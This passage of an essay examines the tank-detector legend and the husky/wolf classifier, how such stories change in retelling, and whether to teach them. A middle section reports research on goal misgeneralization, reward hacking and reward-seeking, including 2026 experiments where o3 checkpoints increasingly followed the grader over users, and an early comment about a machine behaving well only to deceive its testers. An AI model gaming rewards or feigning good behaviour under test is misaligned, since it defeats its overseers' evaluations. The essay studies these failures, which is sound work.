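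In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with feed-forward neural networks. Reinforcement learning is a general framework in which a machine learns to act in ways that earn reward, and a feed-forward network is one algorithm that might do the learning. The distinction is correct, but it doesn't fix Hibbard's proposal. If people use examples to teach the machine what happiness is, many concepts will fit those examples, whichever algorithm the machine uses.

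A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Magical Categories*, a later discussion of the post, asked why a machine clever enough to drug the whole population wouldn't already be able to tell drugged happiness from the real thing. It probably would, but it would not necessarily aim for the one we prefer, and people themselves disagree about which pleasures count as real happiness.

An early comment under Yudkowsky's post changes the argument to one about deception. A machine that valued smiles would get very few by pleasing its programmers compared with the number it could manufacture later, so its main reason for behaving well early on would be to trick them. Better photographs would expose the flaw in the legend's tank detector, but a machine that behaves well because it understands that it is being tested could pass on any photographs.

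Language models are a harder challenge to Yudkowsky's argument. Critics of his post have asked one whether tiny molecular smiley faces would be a good outcome, and it said no. They also note that he ridiculed the idea of training a network on winning and losing chess games, and that neural networks now play chess very well. Defenders answer that a model trained to produce answers people rate highly would say no whatever its goals were. Machines do seem able to learn categories like "a good outcome" from human data, which Yudkowsky's post makes sound nearly hopeless. But the defenders are right that a correct answer doesn't show whether the category guides what the model does.

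Yudkowsky gave a second case, which this dispute doesn't affect. Suppose a machine learned exactly which expressions people call smiles. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was powerful enough, it could wire human faces into permanent smiles. The mistake would be making smiles the goal, since the machine would have classified every face correctly.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

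Researchers no longer need the tank story to illustrate the worry that a machine might learn the wrong goal from good examples. They call this problem goal misgeneralization. A trained agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal its makers did not intend.

In the best-known experiment, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully and ran to the end, often without collecting the coin.

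The coin's position corresponds to the weather in the tank story, but the failure is of a different kind. The CoinRun agent is still good at the game, whereas a tank detector that has learned the weather has no skill useful to an army. This makes the agent's mistake harder to spot and potentially more harmful. Like the husky classifier, the example was constructed deliberately, so it provides little evidence of how often such failures happen by accident.

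In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied agents that learned one or more tasks in sequence. They used more than 100 training pipelines and observed the agents in more than 250 environments unlike those they had trained in. They point to salient features, the ones that stand out, as a driving influence on what the agents did in these new environments. This fits the earlier calculation, in which brightness beat tank shape because it changed the numbers more. Such experiments can reveal which conditions produce unintended goals. But the researchers chose the pipelines, so even an exact failure rate among them would not be the rate in the systems that companies build.

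### Branwen's two dangers

Branwen compares a machine that does its intended task poorly because its makers collected bad data with one that does the wrong task well because they gave it the wrong objective. Varied data tends to reduce a machine's reliance on shortcuts, but no amount of data can fix a wrong objective. In that case, "the better the algorithm is, the more useless (or dangerous) it becomes".

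One of Branwen's examples is a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm described in 1998. The program earned reward for getting closer to a goal but lost none for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. Skill makes this worse, as a simplified version shows. Suppose the goal is 100 metres away, each metre closer earns one point, and the ride ends at the goal. Riding straight there earns 100 points. A circle 10 metres across earns about 10 points per lap, and each lap is about 31 metres long. A learner that falls off after 100 metres gets only about 30 points by circling, so the straight line is better. One that can stay up for three kilometres gets more than 900 points by circling, so it has a reason to ignore the goal.

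More practice on more roads would not help. The designers have to change the reward, for instance by deducting a point for every metre lost, so that a full lap earns nothing.

None of this depends on whether the tank failure happened. The division into two dangers is weak because the CoinRun agent fits neither. Its reward was correct, since it earned points only for the coin. The training levels were at fault, like the training photos in the tank story, but the agent learned to do the wrong thing well. More varied levels can correct this, which supports Branwen's confidence in variety. But if nobody varies the coin's position, a more skilful agent will only be better at reaching the wrong place.

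### What varied training favours

Recent work on reinforcement learning complicates the claim that variety removes shortcuts. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes two behaviours that people often confuse. Reward-hacking means taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers did not intend, as in the example of the circling bicycle. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it, since it behaves as its designers intended, though for a reason they would not have chosen.

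Training can spread a behaviour that nobody rewarded, provided it tends to accompany one that somebody did. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which comes from the theory of evolution. Let *z* be 1 for an answer that shows some trait and 0 for one that does not, and let *w* be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability before rescaling. If the trait of each answer stays fixed, the trait's share of answers changes by

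Cov(*w*, *z*) / (average *w*).

Suppose 20% of answers show the trait, and training multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.5 on average and that of the others by 1. The average multiplier *w* is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. The covariance between *w* and the trait is 0.3 − 1.1 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the share rises by 0.08/1.1, from 20% to about 27%. A small artificial example rewarded only the quality of an action, and some actions had a trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched these changes. The trait could not spread if no action showed it at the start. In the tank story, "answer by the sky" would spread in the same way, because it is correlated with correct answers.

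Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and coauthors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, led to the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

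A crude calculation shows why this could happen. If an agent has 1,000 practice attempts in a single environment, it can practise a local trick or a general strategy up to 1,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, it can practise each local trick at most 10 times, but a strategy that carries over perfectly can still improve on all 1,000 attempts. Variety therefore limits practice at local tricks, as Branwen expects, but it doesn't limit practice at working out what the grader rewards and supplying it, because that strategy works wherever there is a grader.

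This makes reward-seeking a shortcut that adding training environments reinforces. It predicts success throughout training, even though the developers did not mean to teach it. Adding photographs of tanks in the sun stops the weather from predicting whether a tank is present, but adding another graded task rewards the model again for pleasing the grader.

In the more realistic simulations in *Physics of RL*, however, reward-seeking takes over only if it gives the agent an average advantage in skill and carries over between environments at least as well as task-specific skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. The model also assumes that learning to do a task directly does nothing to improve an agent's performance when it reasons about reward, which its author calls "probably pretty unrealistic". One commenter noted that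 arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, also generalises well. Varied training may therefore favour honest general skills just as much.

The few experiments on real models have had conflicting results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that others, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted, and Apollo Research concluded that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applies the same method to Olmo 3, an open model, and finds no such effect. This suggests that the effect is not universal, but it doesn't refute the first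 result, because the models and their training differ. Comparing stages of a run tests the amount of training rather than its variety, so neither experiment settles whether variety favours reward-seeking.

Branwen's ranking of the two dangers also depends on how often each occurs. Branwen writes that objectives with little connection to what people really want are far more common than serious dataset bias, and supports this with a long list of examples. Some, like the bicycle, come from published experiments. Others are hardly better sourced than the tank story. One, about a NASA planning program whose best plan for a Mars mission was to kill two-thirds of the crew, has only an online username as its source.

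A dubious anecdote can still explain how an objective goes wrong, just as the molecular smiley faces can explain Yudkowsky's worry although everyone knows they are invented. But neither a list of striking anecdotes nor the published cases of dataset bias show how often such failures happen. Proof that the tank failure happened would add one case of dataset bias, and we still wouldn't know whether dataset bias is more common than objectives going wrong.

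## Why do the stories last, and should they still be taught?

People misreport the husky experiment even though Ribeiro and colleagues published what they did and wrote that they had made the classifier bad on purpose. These mistakes are informative because anyone can compare them with the paper, whereas the tank story has no known original.

### How the husky experiment changed

Nikolaychuk told both stories in *Dogs, Wolves, Data Science, and Why Machines Must Learn Like Humans Do* (2017), an interview about his work as a data scientist at the telecoms company VEON. In his account, the snow detector was an accident and the dogs stood on grass. The grass isn't in the husky paper, which says only that the huskies had no snow behind them. He also leaves out the heatmaps and the 27 people who looked at them.

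Nikolaychuk then tells the tank story as something an army did, and says this kind of failure "actually happens quite often". He may be right, but one of his examples was deliberate and the other has no known source, so neither is evidence of how often it happens. He taught applied statistics in an online course, so he knew the subject well, but Branwen thinks he simply misremembered the paper. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Branwen jokes that in 25 years students may hear about ecologists who trained a network to count wolves.

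Later writers call the husky classifier a neural network, a change that began in the paper itself. The classifier was a logistic regression, but Ribeiro and colleagues write in their discussion of the results that participants named snow as something "the neural network" was using.

A 2019 summary of the paper on a website of reading notes, also titled *LIME*, adds that the model was "performing quite good on the validation dataset" because the wolves in the training pictures all had snow. A held-out test with the same bias might well have produced a good score, but the paper doesn't report one. The summary also calls the problem over-fitting, although a classifier that does well on held-out pictures has not overfitted.

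Alqaraawi and colleagues correctly say that the researchers trained the biased classifier intentionally, but they wrongly say that participants first saw ten incorrect predictions. Eight of the ten were correct. Ten of the 27 participants trusted the classifier at first, which is understandable after eight correct predictions but would be very odd after none. A two-class classifier that got all ten wrong would also be quite useful, because we could reverse its answers. The mistake is in their review of earlier work and doesn't affect their own experiment.

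Singh, who co-wrote the paper, tells a version of the story in *Explaining Black-Box Machine Learning Predictions*, a set of slides that appeared on a 2018 course page. The slides start with a picture that the classifier labels a wolf and the question "Adopt or not?" A husky follows, with the same question. The next slide reads "Only 1 mistake!" After some other examples, Singh returns to that slide and adds that the team has built a snow detector.

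This is good teaching, because the audience gets a chance to trust the classifier before learning what it does, much as the participants did. The slides also include the study of 27 people, but their text leaves out that the team planted the fault, though Singh may well have said so aloud. Someone who had only the slides could easily conclude that the researchers had tried to build a wolf detector and were surprised by the result.

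| Account | How the snow bias arose | How well the classifier seemed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016 | The researchers planted it | Right on 8 of the 10 predictions shown |
| Nikolaychuk, 2017 | By accident | Not stated |
| Singh's slides | Not stated | "Only 1 mistake!" |
| *LIME* summary, 2019 | Not stated | Well on a validation set |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues, 2020 | The researchers planted it | Wrong on all 10 predictions shown |

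Three of these changes bring the husky experiment closer to the plot of the tank story. The accident, the good validation score and the single mistake all suggest a classifier that seemed to work until someone found out why. The claim of ten incorrect predictions doesn't fit this pattern and looks like an ordinary slip. However, a few accounts can't establish a trend, especially when they are of interest because they differ from the paper.

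Such errors are not rare in research. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, describes a study by Todd and colleagues of 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of them, the cited article did not support the claim at all, and in another 11.1% it was open to other readings, including the opposite one. If each retelling of a finding had an independent 7.2% chance of making an unsupported claim, the chance that ten in a row were all sound would be 0.928¹⁰, or about 47%. Machine learning may have a different error rate, and few stories pass through a single chain of retellings, but errors accumulate even at a low rate.

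Textbooks and courses differ on whether the tank story is true. Among the examples Branwen collected, Null and Lobur's computing textbook presents it as a real military project and still included the story in its third edition. The Rice University lecture also tells it as fact. Rugg's statistics textbook says it is probably an urban legend, and Whitby's beginner's guide calls it an urban myth.

The husky story is also still in use. In 2025, the instructions for *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* gave participants the snow detector as the classic example of shortcut learning.

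### What makes people pass a story on

In *Emotional Selection in Memes* (2001), the psychologists Heath, Bell and Sternberg tested two kinds of explanation for why some urban legends spread better than others. People might pass on a story because it is informative, meaning that it is believable, is useful or has a moral. They might also pass it on because of the emotion it produces. The researchers concentrated on disgust, since it is not obvious why anyone would want to share it.

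In their first study, 63 students at Duke University rated 112 legends, most of them chosen because they contained something disgusting. Each student read 16, and at least eight students rated each legend for emotion, plausibility, plot and other qualities, and for how willing they would be to pass it on. The researchers used regression to estimate how each quality was related to that willingness, holding the others constant. The middle column below gives their results, and the last column is an inference about our two stories, which were not in the study.

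| Quality of the legend | Coefficient | The husky and tank stories |
|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 0.49 | A clever machine turns out to be doing something silly |
| Plausible | 0.34 | Both failures could happen |
| Characters seem real | 0.30 | Weak, since the researchers rarely have names |
| Disgusting | 0.27 | Neither is |
| Surprising | 0.24 | The snow or the weather comes as a twist |
| Rich plot | −0.24 | Both fit into three or four sentences |
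| Moral lesson | No clear effect | Both have one |

The negative coefficient for a rich plot may help to explain how the story of the husky experiment changed. In the original, people judged an animal classifier that had been rigged, and the story makes sense only if the listener knows about the rigging. Nikolaychuk's version is much easier to tell because it leaves out the people judging the classifier and makes the flaw an accident.

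The result for morals is more surprising, because a clear lesson seems the obvious reason both stories succeeded. One explanation is that the study asked students about legends in general, and they saw little moral in most of them (an average rating of 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7). A lecturer who needs an example of biased data is looking for a story with a lesson, and the study did not include people in that position.

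Writers have also drawn different morals from the tank story. Goodacre and colleagues used it in 1994 to show that training examples must be representative. Fraser took it to show that nobody can understand a large network, and Whitby that networks need a well-defined problem. Polis used it in an argument about the human soul, as evidence that a network has no awareness. The story may have lasted more because it suited such different arguments than because of any one lesson.

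Heath and colleagues also ran an experiment using versions of 12 of the legends that they had written with low, medium and high levels of disgust. In one legend, a man has a soda can with a dead rat in it. In the mildest version he smells the rat and drinks nothing, and in the strongest he swallows pieces of it. Each of 42 students read all 12 stories at one level. The students were more willing to pass on the strongest versions than the mildest, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, even though they found the strongest versions less plausible.

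This experiment bears on Kaufman's suggestion that the tank story spread because it lets listeners feel cleverer than experts. To test whether people were gloating, the researchers asked how much the main character suffered or lost dignity. Neither made people more willing to share a story. People were slightly more willing to share stories that produced more contempt, which gives Kaufman's idea some support. But these stories were about rats and sewage, not professors, and solving a puzzle before the experts do may be a different pleasure from watching someone be humiliated.

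In both of these studies, people only said what they would pass on. The third study measured what had spread by counting how many of ten urban-legend websites listed each of the 76 disgusting legends. Each additional disgusting element, such as contact with a rat, raised the chance of a listing on one more site by about 20%. This is better evidence about real behaviour, but it covers only disgust, which plays no part in the husky or tank story.

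Stubbersfield and colleagues tested a wider range of emotions. They asked 120 people to read urban legends and recall them, passing each person's version to the next in a chain of three. People recalled strongly emotional legends more accurately than weakly emotional ones, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant. The effect could therefore extend to amusement, interest and surprise, which are much closer to the emotions the tank story evokes.

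It probably also helps that neither story needs any mathematics. Heath and colleagues cite David Rubin's work on epic poems and ballads, which found that concrete actions that are easy to picture survive retelling better than abstract ideas. "It learned the snow" is much easier to picture than "the label and the background were perfectly correlated in the training sample." Applying Rubin's finding to stories about classifiers is a fairly safe inference.

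Heath gave a simpler account of his research for a general audience in Stanford Magazine's *legendary subjects*, saying that legends spread "not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons". This leaves out plausibility, which increased willingness to share in both studies that measured it.

### A scientific legend with a known beginning

The closest parallel to the husky story is the "Mozart effect", the belief that listening to Mozart makes children cleverer. In 1993, a short report in *Nature* described college students who did better on a test of spatial reasoning after listening to a Mozart sonata for ten minutes. The gain was temporary and equivalent to eight or nine IQ points. A 1999 analysis of 16 studies found the overall effect negligible.

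Bangerter and Heath, in *The Mozart effect* (2004), traced the idea through the 50 largest American newspapers. Over eight years, those papers cited the Mozart report 11.4 times as often as the average for the ten other most-cited *Nature* reports from about the same time. The other reports got about 90% of their citations in the year they came out, compared with only 9% for the Mozart report. Interest rose sharply four years later, after a popular book appeared and politicians in Georgia and Florida passed laws to bring classical music to babies and day-care centres.

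By then the content had shifted from college students toward babies. About 80% of articles on the Mozart effect mentioned college students in 1994, but only about 30% did after 2000. The share mentioning babies rose from zero in 1995 to 55% in 1999, although nobody had studied the effect of music on babies' intelligence. Bangerter and Heath think the idea spread widely because it had changed into something parents cared about. Most of the change in content came before the big rise in coverage, which is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it.

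They also compared 34 states and found more coverage of the Mozart effect where teachers' pay, school spending and test scores were low. They interpret this as a sign of parents' anxiety, which they did not measure. The finding is also hard to apply to our stories, because a story about a bad tank detector raises a worry but, unlike the Mozart effect, offers no solution to it.

The change in content is the better parallel. An accident in which a machine misleads its makers interests far more people than an experiment on how people read explanations, so it would make sense if the accidental version of the husky story spread further. To test this properly, someone would need to follow Bangerter and Heath's method by collecting several hundred accounts, sorting them by year, and counting how many say that the researchers planted the snow.

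Bangerter and Heath also describe "informational credentials", details that make a belief seem well supported, such as a vague reference to scientific studies. The tank story has many of these, including the Pentagon, the 100 photographs of each kind and the vault in Fraser's version, which all sound like recorded facts. The husky story has a much stronger credential, a real and famous paper, which may be why people don't feel the need to read it.

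### Copying without checking

Good storytelling can't be the whole explanation, because dull claims also spread without evidence. In *Scientific telephone*, Drotos, Larson and McMullin (2024) traced an estimate of lichens' global coverage to a 1987 publication that was not peer-reviewed and gave no evidence for the figure. They found that 76 academic articles, cited 4,125 times in total, had repeated the estimate, and that it had appeared another 37 times in popular media. Sometimes the number or its context had changed.

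Writers repeated a lichen statistic because they wanted a figure and trusted whoever had used it last, even though it had no plot, twist or foolish experts. The same habit would be enough to keep lecturers repeating the tank story when they want an example, whatever its emotional appeal.

The Scholarly Kitchen (2014) describes a case even closer to the tank story that Ole Bjørn Rekdal found. Many people have heard that spinach owes its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point, and scientists like this story because it warns against careless work. When Rekdal looked for its source, he found an article by a writer named Hamblin, who gave no reference, name or date for the error. In a passage quoted in *academic urban legends about spinach and iron*, Rekdal says that many authors repeated the story in journals and books. He finds it more convincing that the high figures came from contaminated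 samples or from confusing dried spinach with fresh.

The tank story has the same irony. People tell it to warn against trusting a good result without checking the source of the data, but many of them have not looked into the story's origin.

People who doubt the tank story don't necessarily stop telling it. At least eight of the tellers in Branwen's collection, from Dreyfus and Dreyfus in 1992 to Whitby in 2012, called it a legend or a myth, or said it might not be true. At least as many told it as fact. Such warnings are also easily lost, as Fraser's was when Null and Lobur copied his story.

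Even a debunking can end up supporting the story it debunks. The AI Incident Database lists *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* as one of the reports under Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks". The database's copy includes the accounts by Minsky and Whitby but leaves out Branwen's reasons for thinking that the failure probably never happened. The title should warn anyone who opens the report, but someone who only counts the incidents or reads their names would take Incident 29 for another real failure.

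Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, measured how often this happens with another popular idea, the Hawthorne effect. This is the supposed tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is studying them. The researchers read 613 articles that cite three well-known articles arguing against the effect. Of these 613, the effect was accepted by 468 and rejected by only 40, and the other 105 were neutral. Among the 468 that accepted it, 404 cited the critical article as if it supported the effect, presumably because many of the writers had not read it or had misunderstood it.

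The criticism may still have worked. Researchers who were convinced by it would probably stop mentioning the Hawthorne effect, so they would have no reason to cite anything about it. Letrud and Hernes acknowledge that these researchers could be the majority. They suspect that debunking may help spread a myth, but citation counts can't show what would have happened without the debunking. The Mozart effect is a more encouraging case. Newspaper coverage of it peaked in late 1999, along with publications that challenged it, and then interest gradually declined. Bangerter and Heath warn that the decline might have come anyway, because people lose interest in an idea that everyone already knows.

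### The case for telling it anyway

Fraser thought it "doesn't really matter" whether the tank story is true, because he saw it as a perfect illustration of the biggest problem with neural networks. The problem he meant was opacity, not biased data. He believed any trained network with more than a few dozen neurons was "virtually impossible to analyze and understand", so nobody could tell whether it was cheating. He gave the example of investors who hesitate to trust a system that predicts the stock market well for reasons they can't see.

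His story is a poor illustration of this, because the researchers solve the mystery by looking at the photographs and never need to understand the network. The story may also be invented, so it can't be evidence about whether people can analyse a large network.

The better defence of Fraser's position is that an example can explain something without having happened. Anyone can work out that a rule based on the weather would pass the legend's held-out test, whether or not an army ever took the photographs. Physics and philosophy teachers routinely use imaginary cases, such as ones about trains and lifts, without objection.

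But people know those cases are imaginary. Fraser tells his story as history, giving a decade, a budget and a client, and mentions only at the end that it might be apocryphal. A student who hears it that way learns correctly that a classifier can learn a shortcut, but also comes to believe that one ruined an expensive military project, for which there is no evidence.

### The case against

Branwen thinks people should stop telling the tank story, even as a useful untruth, partly because discussions of AI risk already rely too much on fiction, with *The Terminator* coming up depressingly often. Branwen also objects that the story hides how common and serious dataset bias is, gives toolmakers nothing to test their methods on, and makes failures look obvious and amusing.

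The objection about frequency is correct, but it applies to real cases too. A student who learns about Dietterich's insects doesn't find out how common such accidents are. But a real case can show the size of the damage. In most versions of the legend, the network drops from a perfect score to guessing. The pooled pneumonia network's AUC fell only from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana. Someone who expects a shortcut to cause a total collapse might see a drop that size and conclude that nothing was wrong.

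The point about toolmakers is a good argument against the tank story and for the husky experiment. Branwen notes that LIME's developers could not use stories about Russian tanks, because they needed cases on which to show that their method worked. They therefore built a classifier whose fault they knew. An invented failure is fine for this purpose if it comes with pictures and a program.

Branwen also fears that the amusing story makes people complacent, and that it makes neural networks look like toys that don't work outside the laboratory. The complacency would come from how easy the clue is to spot. Anyone who compares the photographs in the legend can see the difference in the weather, but real clues, such as the faint marks that resizing leaves in a picture, can be much harder to find. These effects are possible but harder to judge, because Branwen offers no evidence about what listeners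 conclude. They might just as well become more suspicious of perfect scores.

Dietterich's experience is the only evidence here about whether knowing the tank story keeps researchers from repeating the mistake. He knew the story, and his group still photographed insects one kind at a time. This counts against the idea that a memorable story is enough to change what people do. But it is only one case, and researchers who remembered the story, shuffled their specimens and avoided the problem would have had nothing to report.

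An experiment could compare ways of teaching the lesson. One class of students could hear the tank story as fact, another could hear it as a legend, and a third could learn about the insects and the bubbles. A month later, each student would plan how to photograph 54 boxes of insects, one kind to a box. The useful measure would be how many students mixed the boxes. Stubbersfield and colleagues' results suggest that students would remember an amusing story well, but they might do so without applying it.

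Medicine has faced a similar choice. For years, writers quoted William Stewart, a former US Surgeon General, as saying that the fight against infectious disease was over. *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart* concludes that he never promoted this idea. The quotation grew out of second-hand spoken references to remarks he had made more than two decades earlier. But documents from 1948 to the mid-1980s show that many doctors did believe medicine had conquered infections. Writers can therefore make the same point without using the false quotation or blaming Stewart.

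The same reasoning applies to biased data. When Fraser wrote in 1998, a lecturer might have struggled to find a well-measured example involving images. That is no longer true, so Branwen has the stronger argument about teaching the tank story as history. Fraser's position still holds for using the story as an exercise, if the teacher says from the start that it is one.

Branwen's objection to untrue stories doesn't apply to the husky experiment, as long as people tell it accurately. The version in which the classifier's flaw was an accident is as false as any version of the tank story. It is also unfair to the three researchers, because it makes them look careless when they created the flaw on purpose.

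### How to tell them accurately

Warnings get lost when they come at the end, as Fraser's did, because the story works perfectly well without them. It is safer to build the warning into the plot, so that the story stops making sense if someone leaves it out. That is only an inference from a few lost warnings, but it costs nothing to try. A teacher could tell the husky story like this:

In 2016, three researchers tested whether people could spot a faulty classifier. They made one by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so it learned to label photographs with snow as "wolf". They showed ten of its answers to 27 people who had studied machine learning. Twelve people mentioned the snow or the background, and 25 did after seeing heatmaps of what the classifier was using.

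And the tank story like this:

In the tank-detection legend, an army photographs tanks only on cloudy days and empty woods only on sunny days, then trains a network to tell the pictures apart. On other photographs from the same days, a network that has learned to recognize the weather will score as well as one that has learned to recognize tanks. People have told this as a true story since the early 1990s, but nobody has found any record that it happened.
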